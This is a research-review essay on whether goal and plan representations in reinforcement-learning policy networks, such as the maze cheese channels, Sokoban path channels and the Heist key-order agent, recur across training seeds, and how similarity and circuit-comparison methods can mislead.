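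Even a well-calibrated similarity score can only show that two networks are related in some way, and two maze networks that receive the same pictures almost certainly are. An untrained network and a network trained towards another target would be more demanding baselines. If two cheese-seeking networks trained from different seeds are no more alike than a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker, their similarity has little to do with the goal.

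### Testing for a shared interpretation

A direct test would check whether two networks carry out the same procedure, regardless of what their activations look like. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes such a test that doesn't require a description of the procedure. It starts from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

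In practice, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should win only about half the time. With f as the share of comparisons it wins, their score, called congruity, is

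1 − |2f − 1|

which is 1 if f is one half and 0 if the variant always wins. They measure closeness by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other, so extra copies of a signal should matter less than they do for CKA.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose procedures they knew. They hand-coded six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and generated 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between networks that sort the list by different procedures, and 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy would not have distinguished the procedures.

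Sun and Toneva then compared language models completing the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in two GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly close to a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why. The models differ in size and family, so the experiment does not measure how much the seed matters.

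Applying the test to maze networks would require a reliable circuit for each one. The eleven cheese channels are not enough, because Mini and colleagues suspect that other parts of the network also help the mouse find the cheese, and altering those parts might change the procedure the variants are supposed to preserve. Congruity also covers the whole computation in the layers compared, so two networks that mark the cheese identically but plan their routes differently could get a low score.

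## Does the Sokoban network's plan representation recur in other seeds?

Taufeeque and colleagues studied five networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban and differ only in their seed, and labelled channels in each by what they predict. This comparison needs no similarity measure and is the closest published counterpart to searching several maze networks for cheese channels. However, most of the labels concern the route to a target rather than the target itself, and the researchers examined only one of the five networks closely.

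### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used here have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 playing area.

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each. Unlike the maze network, it has memory, because each layer's activations (its hidden state) carry over to the next move. It runs through all three layers three times before every move. Its designers did not give it the rules of Sokoban or a search procedure.

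Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. The reward was +10 for finishing a level, +1 for each box placed on a target, −1 for each box removed from one, and −0.1 per step. The network they studied closely solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. It solves 81.3% of the medium-difficulty levels if it can process the first picture for six extra steps before it moves, which suggests that it uses the time to improve a plan.

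This network is one of five trained seeds, and *Trained learned planners*, the description published with the weights, lists it as the best of its type. It is therefore not a random pick from the five, and its channels may be easier to interpret than those of a typical seed.

### One network, channel by channel

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of this network's hidden state by hand.

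| What the channels mark | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 (3 up, 6 down, 5 left, 6 right) |
| Squares from which the player will move in one direction | 10 (3 up, 2 down, 1 left, 4 right) |
| Routes that combine two or more directions | 29 |
| Objects, mainly targets ("entity" channels) | 8 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Nothing recognizable | 21 |

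The channels in the first three rows are the 59 *path channels*. If a box's route goes two squares down and then two squares right, two cells are active in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

The eight entity channels are the nearest equivalent of the maze network's cheese channels, although some of them also respond to boxes or to the player. A regression supports the distinction between entity and path channels. Predictions based only on the visible objects had an average correlation of 0.71 with the entity channels but 0.21 with the box channels. Adding the network's future moves raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.66, respectively. The entity channels therefore mostly encode the current picture, while the box channels encode what will happen later.

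The network builds a route with its *plan extension kernels*. Each kernel is a 3 × 3 grid of weights through which one channel influences another. Filters applied to the picture first activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets. In a "right" channel, a forward kernel then activates the square to the right of each active square, which extends a path away from a box. A backward kernel activates the square to the left, which extends a path back from a target. Kernels that connect channels for different directions let the path turn, but they are weaker, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it.

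Walls produce negative values, and the same kernels carry these back along the path and erase dead ends. When a square has two candidate directions, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good routes. The network normally settled on one route, but when they zeroed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both stayed active.

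Information about the targets enters this process in at least two places. The filters applied to the picture start the backward paths, and entity channels help stop a path at the target.

The process also affects which route the network takes. The researchers set the hidden state to contain two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network took the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. It seems to take whichever route connects first, regardless of length. In normal play this is usually the shortest route, because shorter routes take less time to complete.

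### Clearing and editing the channels

To test whether the network relies on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous value to zero at each step and let the network recompute the channel from the current picture and the other channels. This removes what the channel had stored from earlier steps but keeps its activity closer to the normal range than zeroing the whole channel would.

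| Channels cleared | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The random set has as many channels as the second row, so the number of path channels alone does not explain why they matter more.

The test is much less informative about the goal. The entity channels are among the 37 others, and the targets are visible in every picture, so the network can immediately restore most of what these channels hold. So a small loss after clearing their memory doesn't show that the network could work without them. The only hint about a single entity channel comes from an informal note in the paper's appendix, which says that ablating channel 10 of the middle layer changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels. That channel responds to boxes and the player's future positions as well as targets, and the note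 includes no control.

The researchers also edited channels to make the player take a different action from the one the network had chosen. They measured success on 10,000 moves.

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, marked across the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, marked at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 53.2% |

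The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels feed almost directly into the choice of action. The score for box movement is better evidence of a plan that guides behaviour. Player-movement channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and their score is probably low because the researchers also included moves where the player was pushing one. They did not report a score for the entity channels. An equivalent of the maze experiment would mark a false target in those channels and check whether the player pushes a box onto it.

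### Several channels for one direction

The network has three to six box channels per direction. Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons why the extra channels are useful. Neither reason is that they serve as backups, though they look like the redundancy that Mini and colleagues inferred from eleven cheese channels.

One reason is that a path grows faster when channels in several layers extend it in turn, since a 3 × 3 kernel moves information only one square at a time. On a 20 × 20 level, paths had grown 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

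The other reason is timing. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term and mainly represent moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead, while the other 13 are short-term and cover roughly the next 10 steps. If one box has to move right across a square and another later has to move down across it, a short-term "right" channel represents the first move and a long-term "down" channel holds the second. Once the first box has passed, the "right" channel stops inhibiting the short-term "down" channel, which then takes over the second move. With only short-term channels, the two plans would conflict at that square.

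The two types of channel also respond differently to the same intervention. Changing negative values at blocked squares to positive ones prevented the erasure of the neighbouring part of the path in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The comparison is imperfect because negative values in short-term channels have other uses too, such as suppressing a competing direction, although this is itself a difference in function between the two types.

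The random ablation is also evidence against the box channels for each direction being interchangeable copies. Removing 37 of the 59 path channels at random leaves at least one box channel for every direction about 60% of the time. If one per direction were enough, the loss should often have been small, but the random set caused over 70% of the loss that clearing all 59 did. Some of that loss will have come from removing player-movement and combined channels, so this argument isn't conclusive.

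Some channels may still be true duplicates. In the paper's list, four pairs of box channels share the same direction, time range and layer. For example, channels 17 and 19 of the middle layer both mark downward moves in the near future. According to the informal notes, channel 19 may be a "follower", which might make it a copy or a later stage of the same computation. Clearing each channel alone and then both together would help to tell which, but the paper reports no such test. The evidence so far suggests that overlapping channels do different parts of the work, but how much they also back each other up is unknown.

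### Four more seeds

For the other four networks, Taufeeque and colleagues labeled channels automatically instead of inspecting them by hand. They measured how well each channel's activity predicts future moves in each direction using the AUC, which is the probability that the channel is more active at a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than at one where it won't. Chance is 0.5, and a channel received a label if its AUC was above 0.95. The method also tried small shifts of the grid and both signs of the activity, because channels in the original network often mark a square one or two away from the real one, and some mark it with negative values.

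A path channel counted as long-term if it predicted moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move, and as short-term if the reverse was true. The first row of the table shows the result of applying the same method to the original network.

| Network | Box | Player | Long-term | Short-term | Next action at player's square | Next action across grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 | 3 | 4 |
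| A | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 | 3 | 3 |

Every network has box channels, player channels and both time ranges. Each has at least 21 box channels for four directions, so having several channels per direction seems to recur too.

The exact counts are less reliable. In the original network, the method found 31 box channels, while manual inspection had found 20. Its labels for box and player channels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of 73.7%, so very roughly a quarter were wrong or missing. It also missed one of the four channels that mark the next action at the player's square. The count of three in networks A and D may therefore reflect a labelling error rather than a real difference.

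The AUC threshold may explain some of the extra box channels. Suppose boxes will move right from 5 of 100 squares, in other directions from another 5, and not at all from the remaining 90. A channel that marks all ten squares equally has an AUC of about 0.97 for moves to the right, because no box will move from 90 of the other 95 squares. It would be counted as a "right" channel even though it doesn't distinguish right from other directions. Some of the 29 channels that combine directions could have been counted for this reason, and the same could have happened in the other seeds.

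The kernels are better evidence that the seeds share a mechanism, because the researchers looked directly at the weights. They averaged the kernels of the box channels in each network and found the forward and backward extension pattern every time. The evidence for competition between directions is a little less clear. The figure caption attributes it to all the networks, but the text says "most" have it. Averages can also hide variation between kernels. In the original network, many of the individual "down" kernels shown match the ideal pattern, but most do not.

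The paper doesn't report channel numbers for the other seeds, or whether the long-term channels are in the same layers in every seed. The layers would be more informative, because we wouldn't expect channel numbers to match across seeds.

The researchers did not repeat the ablations or the edits on the four networks, or report on the kernels that let a path turn. They also did not test whether the other networks prefer the route that connects first. Most importantly for the question of how goals are represented, they did not label entity channels, so it is unknown whether every seed marks the targets in its hidden state, and in how many channels. Anyone could check this, because FAR AI's public *learned-planner* repository contains the checkpoints of all five training runs.

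The replication therefore supports the claim that the same kind of representation recurs across seeds. Networks from different seeds mark future moves on a map and have similar kernels for extending them, but they probably use different numbers of channels. Five networks are too few to rule out rare exceptions.

### Probes in a separately trained network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar plan representation in another network of the same design. They trained it for only 250 million steps, gave it a symbolic description of each square instead of colours, and set the penalty per step at 0.01 instead of 0.1. The two studies therefore agree despite some differences in the training setup.

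They used linear probes, each of which reads the 32 activations at one square in one layer. One kind predicts which way a box will next leave the square, or that none will. The other predicts which direction the player will next enter it from. Both did much better than probes that read the raw observation. Giving a probe the eight neighbouring squares as well barely helped, so the network stores the plan for a square mainly at that square. Probes worked about equally well in all three layers.

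To test whether the plan guides behaviour, the experimenters built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. They added the probes' directions to the activations to make the network represent the long route as its plan. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of the first set, and the box took it in 56% to 81% of the second. Adding random vectors of similar size produced the long route in 4% to 34% of cases.

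This is causal evidence from a second network, and there is none for the four additional seeds. It doesn't show that the second network has path channels, because a probe can combine all 32 channels, and the plan could be spread across them or concentrated in a few. In the original network, intervening through probes worked less well than intervening on individual channels. Editing through a box-movement probe succeeded at most 82.5% of the time in the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, compared with 86.3% for editing the box channels. For player movement, the rates were 20.7% and 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the probes also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan without causing the behaviour.

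### How much does the architecture explain?

All five seeds share one architecture, which probably explains part of their agreement. A convolutional layer preserves the layout of the picture, so it can easily use a map. Its 3 × 3 kernels reach only neighbouring squares, so a route has to grow step by step. Any network of this type that builds routes probably needs something like extension kernels.

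The network could mix all four directions across the 32 channels of a layer and still recover them with suitable weights, so the architecture does not guarantee the single-direction channels that recur in five seeds. It may encourage them, however, by applying its nonlinear functions to each channel separately.

Bush and colleagues also varied the architecture. A network with one layer that runs nine times per move represented future box and player movements much like the original. In a network with nine layers that each run once per move, box movements were clearly readable only in layers 6 to 8, and player movements only in layers 8 and 9. Edits to the box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8.

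They then tested a ResNet, a convolutional network that has no memory between moves. Probes for box movement improved until about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and probes for player movement until about the sixteenth. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in a smaller ResNet, where a probe that read all the layers predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%. A network can therefore form this kind of plan without memory between moves. But all these networks are convolutional, and Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a different architecture, such as a transformer, might learn a different algorithm.

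Bush and colleagues got a different result when they trained the original architecture on another game, Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a 13 × 13 maze while ghosts chase them. They first looked for the representation of the player's future movement found in Sokoban, but saw little sign of it. After some experimentation, they could read out which squares the player would enter within the next 16 steps. A probe needed the neighbouring squares to read the direction as well, so either the network spreads the direction over several squares or it represents only the visits.

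The network often seemed to plan a path towards a nearby object, such as a pill or an edible ghost, and to change large parts of it as the game went on. That would make sense because the ghosts move, so a plan for the whole episode would soon be out of date. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. The results come from one network, and the experimenters tried more than one description before finding one that worked and reported no interventions. Still, the results suggest that the architecture alone does not determine what the network represents, and that the agreement between the Sokoban seeds depends partly on the game.

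## Do networks with equal accuracy use the same circuit?

Researchers have compared dozens or thousands of networks simpler than the Sokoban agents, and in a few cases they tested every possible set of components. These networks store bits, add numbers or complete sentences. Because none of them pursues a goal, comparing them can't show whether two policy networks represent a target in the same way, but it does show how much of a mechanism recurs from seed to seed when accuracy stays the same.

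Much of this work tests the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the claim that analogous features and circuits recur across models. "Analogous" can mean at least three things. Two networks may share an algorithm, the series of steps from input to output. They may share the geometry of their activity, so that inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Or they may share exact components, such as the same number of units in the same layers.

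### Thirty networks that track parity

He and colleagues trained thirty recurrent networks, each with six hidden units. Like the Sokoban network, these networks have memory. They read a sequence of bits one at a time and report after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, a task called running parity. All thirty were 100% accurate on the 64 possible six-bit sequences.

To find the units that carry the parity, the experimenters ran a network on three bits of a "base" sequence and, separately, on three bits of a "donor" sequence. They set some hidden units to their donor values, left the others at their base values, and ran the network on three more bits. Suppose the base is 100, the donor is 110 and the last three bits are 010. The base sequence then has two 1s in total and the donor sequence has three, so the correct final answer is "even" for the base and "odd" for the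 donor. If the network answers "odd", the replaced units carried the parity.

With only 512 combinations of base, donor and ending, and 64 sets of units, He and colleagues could calculate every set's success rate exactly. At a 90% threshold, the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

The networks therefore differ in their components, but they may all use the same algorithm. The simplest algorithm stores a single bit and flips it whenever a 1 arrives. Two networks could both do this even if one held the bit mostly in two units and the other spread it over four. With such short sequences, a network could also count the ones and output whether the count is odd. Neither the accuracy nor the size of the set shows which method a network uses.

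### Five language models with different seeds

He and colleagues ran a similar test on the sentences about Mary and John. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same size, which Stanford researchers had trained with the same recipe but different seeds. This time the base and donor prompts differed only in which name appeared twice. At the last word of the base prompt, they replaced the outputs of some attention heads with those from the donor prompt.

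| Model | Success of best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% (layer.head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

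All six models complete between 98.9% and 99.8% of the sentences correctly, but GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the others needs two. In tests of all 10,296 pairs of heads in each model, no pair passed in GPT-2 small, and exactly one passed in each of the other five.

The difference between two heads and three is not evidence about seeds, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately and the Stanford models also scale their attention scores differently in each layer. Only the five Stanford models differ from one another in seed alone, and at this threshold the head count is the same in all five.

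The heads are also in nearly the same layers. Each pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. The head numbers differ, but numbering within a layer is arbitrary, as it is for channels. The five models are therefore more alike than their lists of heads suggest, although heads at the same depth may still do different jobs. In GPT-2 small, the three heads belong to a group of four that earlier work identified as steering later heads away from the repeated name. If the layer-8 heads in the Stanford models did the same, that would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

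### Why the count jumps

At a threshold of 95%, three of the five seed models still need two heads, while seeds 49 and 343 need three. Raising the threshold from 90% to just 91% would separate those two seeds from the others, because their best pairs of heads succeed in 90.7% and 90.5% of cases.

The count jumps because it turns a continuous success rate into a whole number. With a 90% threshold, seeds 81 and 343 have the same count, although the success rates of their best pairs differ by seven percentage points. Raising the threshold to 96% would give seeds 21 and 777 different counts, although their best pairs differ by less than one point. The count also depends on which prompts are sampled. The success rates are exact for the 2,048 prompt pairs in the test, but with a new sample of that size, a rate of 90.5% would typically move by about 0.6 points, which could put it below the 90% threshold.

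Training can move a network across the threshold in the same way. He et al. followed the seed-21 model through the second half of its training.

| Training steps | Success of best pair | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95.8% | 2 |
| 250,000 | 93.7% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 94.4% | 3 |
| 350,000 | 94.0% | 3 |
| 400,000 | 96.3% | 2 |

The model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout. The same heads probably contributed slightly less to the answer for a while; the model is unlikely to have abandoned one algorithm and later returned to it. In one of the parity networks, the count likewise fell from four to three early in training, when the best set of three units rose past 90%.

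A comparison of seeds should therefore report the best success rate for sets of each size as well as the count. For two maze networks, an experimenter could insert a false cheese position into one channel, then two, then three, and plot how often the mouse goes to that position. Similar curves would be better evidence of agreement than equal counts.

### The same fixed points in different shapes

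The geometry of two networks' activity can differ even when the computation looks the same. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compared 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 seeds per combination.

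In one task, the network has three inputs, each of which occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and it has to remember the last pulse on each, which gives eight possible combinations. A typical trained network has a stable *fixed point* for each combination, a state that stays the same until a new pulse arrives. These eight states lie roughly at the corners of a cube. The network also has unstable fixed points between the corners, and its activity moves from these to one of the corners.

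The study compared the networks' geometry using a measure that finds the directions in which two sets of activations correlate best. The networks fell into clear groups by architecture and activation function. The study then reduced each network to a graph whose nodes were fixed points and whose links were weighted by the probability of moving from one to another. These graphs were very similar across all architectures. The networks therefore seem to use the same algorithm with different geometries, since fixed points can be arranged differently without changing the transitions between them.

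A high geometric similarity score can also reflect the architecture rather than anything the networks learned. In the same study, some networks trained to add up one noisy signal and ignore another resembled untrained networks more than they resembled trained networks with a different activation function.

The evidence for a universal algorithm also has a weakness. The graph comparison requires equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks that didn't have the most common number. These made up less than 10% of the population, but they are the networks most likely to have found another solution. In the adding task, networks still grouped by activation function when compared by the arrangement of their fixed points. The simplest architecture kept the running total along a single direction of its activity, while the others spread it over several. The study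 mainly compares architectures, so it gives little detail on how much networks of one type vary between seeds.

In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained networks with identical settings and found qualitatively different solutions on several tasks. These solutions fell into a handful of types. A network's activity on familiar inputs only partly predicted its type, so two networks can be hard to tell apart without testing them on unfamiliar inputs.

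Sometimes only part of the solution varies between networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learn to switch between rhythms. In most training runs, the group of units behind the slowest rhythm stayed relatively independent of the other groups, but the mechanism for switching differed between runs.

Networks may share a solution because of how they were trained, rather than because the task requires it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that steers training towards unusual solutions by penalising a new network whenever a linear map from earlier networks' activity can predict its own. The resulting networks still solved the tasks, but without relying on the fixed points that ordinary training tends to find. They kept the information in patterns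 of activity that changed over time, and some did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions.

### What makes solutions more or less alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied when networks trained from different seeds reach similar solutions. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering bits, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from its direction and speed of movement. In each condition, they trained 50 networks from different initial weights, stopping each one when it reached a fixed, low error. They measured variation among the networks in three ways.

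The behavioural measure is the standard deviation of the networks' errors when the trials, or the delay between the pulses, are twice as long as in training. It shows how differently the networks respond to a situation they were not trained on.

For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule A to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones. The distance between networks x and y is

min ‖Aₓ − C·A_y·C⁻¹‖

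where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. Two networks are close if their activity evolves in the same way, even when it points in different directions.

For weights, they reordered the units of one network to match the other as well as possible and measured the difference that remained between the recurrent weights. With W₁ and W₂ as the two weight matrices, this is

min ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

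over all reorderings P.

| Change | Variation in behaviour | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less | Less | More |
| Stronger feature learning | More | Less | More |
| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalty favouring sparse or simply structured weights | Less | Less | Less |

The first row supports Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. But the weights became more varied as the dynamics converged. Huang and colleagues suggest this happens because harder tasks move the weights further from their random starting values, so the networks end up further apart. Whether harder tasks appear to make networks more alike therefore depends on whether a researcher compares their dynamics or their weights.

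The second row matters most for learned goals. Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. When Huang and colleagues strengthened feature learning, the networks' dynamics on the training task became more alike, but their errors on trials longer than those used in training became more varied. Huang and colleagues think the networks may have overfitted the training data.

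The effect of size depends on how the experimenter enlarges the network. Widening a recurrent network usually weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied. Huang and colleagues saw the consistent drop in the third row after adjusting the training to keep feature learning constant.

These differences between networks are much larger than measurement noise. When the researchers split one network's activity in half and compared the halves, the distance was on average about a tenth of that between networks. The four factors affected the geometry of the activity less consistently than they affected the dynamics, which is another sign that one can change without the other.

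Huang and colleagues leave to future work tasks with several qualitatively different solutions, such as a maze in which both the cheese and the corner earn the reward. Making the maze harder might reduce the number of ways networks learn to navigate it without making them any more likely to agree on whether to seek the cheese or the corner.

### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known dispute about whether equally accurate networks use the same algorithm concerns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 8 is 4.

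In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer solves this task. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers. It then uses trigonometric identities to add the angles of a and b, and gets the answer from the combined angle. It does this on several circles with different values of w.

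*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the analysis to a wider class of operations. The networks consistently learned algorithms from one family, but which ones each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. In modular addition, for example, two networks could both add angles but use different circles.

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported a different algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*, which He and colleagues cite as an example of networks that were trained alike but compute differently. A "pizza" network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles:

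½[(cos wa, sin wa) + (cos wb, sin wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction on the right depends only on the sum a + b. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8, so a network can identify the sum from the line.

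This method's weakness comes from the first factor on the right. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A pizza network needs other circles to find the sum in such cases. Researchers can therefore tell the algorithms apart, because the signal from one circle depends on a − b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in settings and initial weights could lead to either algorithm, and that some networks ran several in parallel.

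McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) disagreed with this reading in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that the apparently different solutions are versions of one procedure. In this procedure, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining several groups leaves only one candidate.

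Both sides can be right, because they describe the computation at different levels of detail. Averaging and adding angles use different formulas, but both can serve the same overall plan of combining partial clues. So whether two networks share an algorithm depends partly on how finely a researcher describes it. The finer description can matter for predicting how a network handles unfamiliar inputs, since a pizza network, unlike a clock network, has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on any single circle.

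### When different circuits hide one mechanism

Even a difference between two circuits from the same network may mean little. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task, in which a model that has read "A B C D" and later sees "A B C" should continue with "D". They used an automated method that removes the model's internal connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal affects the output.

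The experiment used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control condition. Three runs per condition on each of five language models gave 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. The models appeared to process rare and common words by separate mechanisms.

Further tests did not support this. Connections the method found for only one band also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands did not disrupt the copying either. Running the method repeatedly on the same band also produced different circuits, so it seems to pick one of many subsets of connections that work equally well.

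A negative result like this could also come from tests that are too weak. To rule that out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in those six. The tests could still miss very small effects or specialisation inside a single component.

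The way researchers test a circuit can also hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the method had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

They did not compare seeds, but their results suggest a baseline for doing so. Before attributing a difference between two networks to the seed, a researcher should extract the circuit several times from each network and check that the difference is larger than the variation among those extractions.

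He and colleagues avoid the problem for pairs of heads by testing every pair. Exactly one pair passed in each Stanford model, so the heads they list can't be an arbitrary choice among many equally good pairs. The heads may still carry out the same steps in every model, which a stitching test on the two heads could check.

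## How far does a result from one seed and one environment reach?

Studies of simple networks can cover thousands of training runs, but most of what researchers know about goals inside policy networks comes from one network in one game. In their first post, Mini and colleagues call the maze network "the first and only net we looked at". They picked it because it misgeneralizes and looked interesting, so it isn't a random sample of the networks training could produce. Their paper still suggests that policy networks in general "may be well-understood as pursuing multiple context-dependent goals". How widely this claim applies depends on how much goal representations vary between seeds and environments.

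### An agent that collects keys in a fixed order

The closest follow-up to the maze study examined an agent that plays Heist, a game in which the agent moves through a maze to reach a gem behind up to three locked doors. Each lock opens with a key of the same colour, and the agent always has to collect the blue key first, then the green one, then the red one. The agent can therefore have up to four targets in one episode, one after another.

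The researchers used PPO to train a small network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps. They generated new levels throughout training because the network did not learn a successful policy from a fixed set.

To see how the network represents its targets, the researchers recorded a walk through a T-shaped maze. At every step, they gave the network four versions of the picture, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem at the end of the arm. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different average levels, which is not what we would expect if each target had its own channels. During the walk, a channel's average responses to the different objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fifth.

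These correlations are weaker evidence of sharing than they seem, because the four pictures differ in only one object. A channel that ignored that object would have a correlation of 1. The differences in level are more informative because they show that the channels' responses depend on which object is there.

If the level of activity marks the current target, adding the same number to every activation in a layer should change the target. The researchers tried this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with a different object in each arm. The unedited agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials, even though it could have gone straight to the gem. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, the agent took the green key first in 94%.

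Other targets were harder to select. In the same layer, the best offset for the red key, −5.8, worked in 52% of trials, and no offset led to the gem in more than about 3%. An offset of +0.3 in the second layer led to the red key in 75% of trials, and the best result for the gem, 50%, came from the first layer. The researchers found these offsets by trying many values and say it is hard to predict which value leads to which object.

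Their explanation is that activity in the last convolutional layer becomes less negative as the agent collects objects. In one episode, the average of channel 18 rose from −12.6 to −0.8. A positive offset would then make the activity resemble a later stage, when the green key is next. But the red key comes after the green one, so steering the agent to it should take a larger positive offset, and in this layer it took a negative one. The researchers say they are uncertain why. The level of activity affects which target the agent pursues, but it does not seem to be a simple scale from the first target to the last.

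### Blanking out parts of the maze

The layout of activity within a channel shows the mechanism more clearly. Strongly negative values cover the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and the values around an object jump towards zero once the agent has collected it. The researchers call this spatial gating. When they set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm in 100% of trials, although nothing blocked the others. After they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whichever objects those arms contained. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so this is stronger causal evidence than the offsets.

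The researchers describe the negative values in two ways that don't fit together well. The first is that the values suppress targets the agent should pursue later. If so, zeroing an arm should release the target there and attract the agent, but the agent stayed away. That result fits the second description, that negative values mark places worth visiting. Zeroing an arm would then hide it from later layers, much as subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide the cheese from the mouse.

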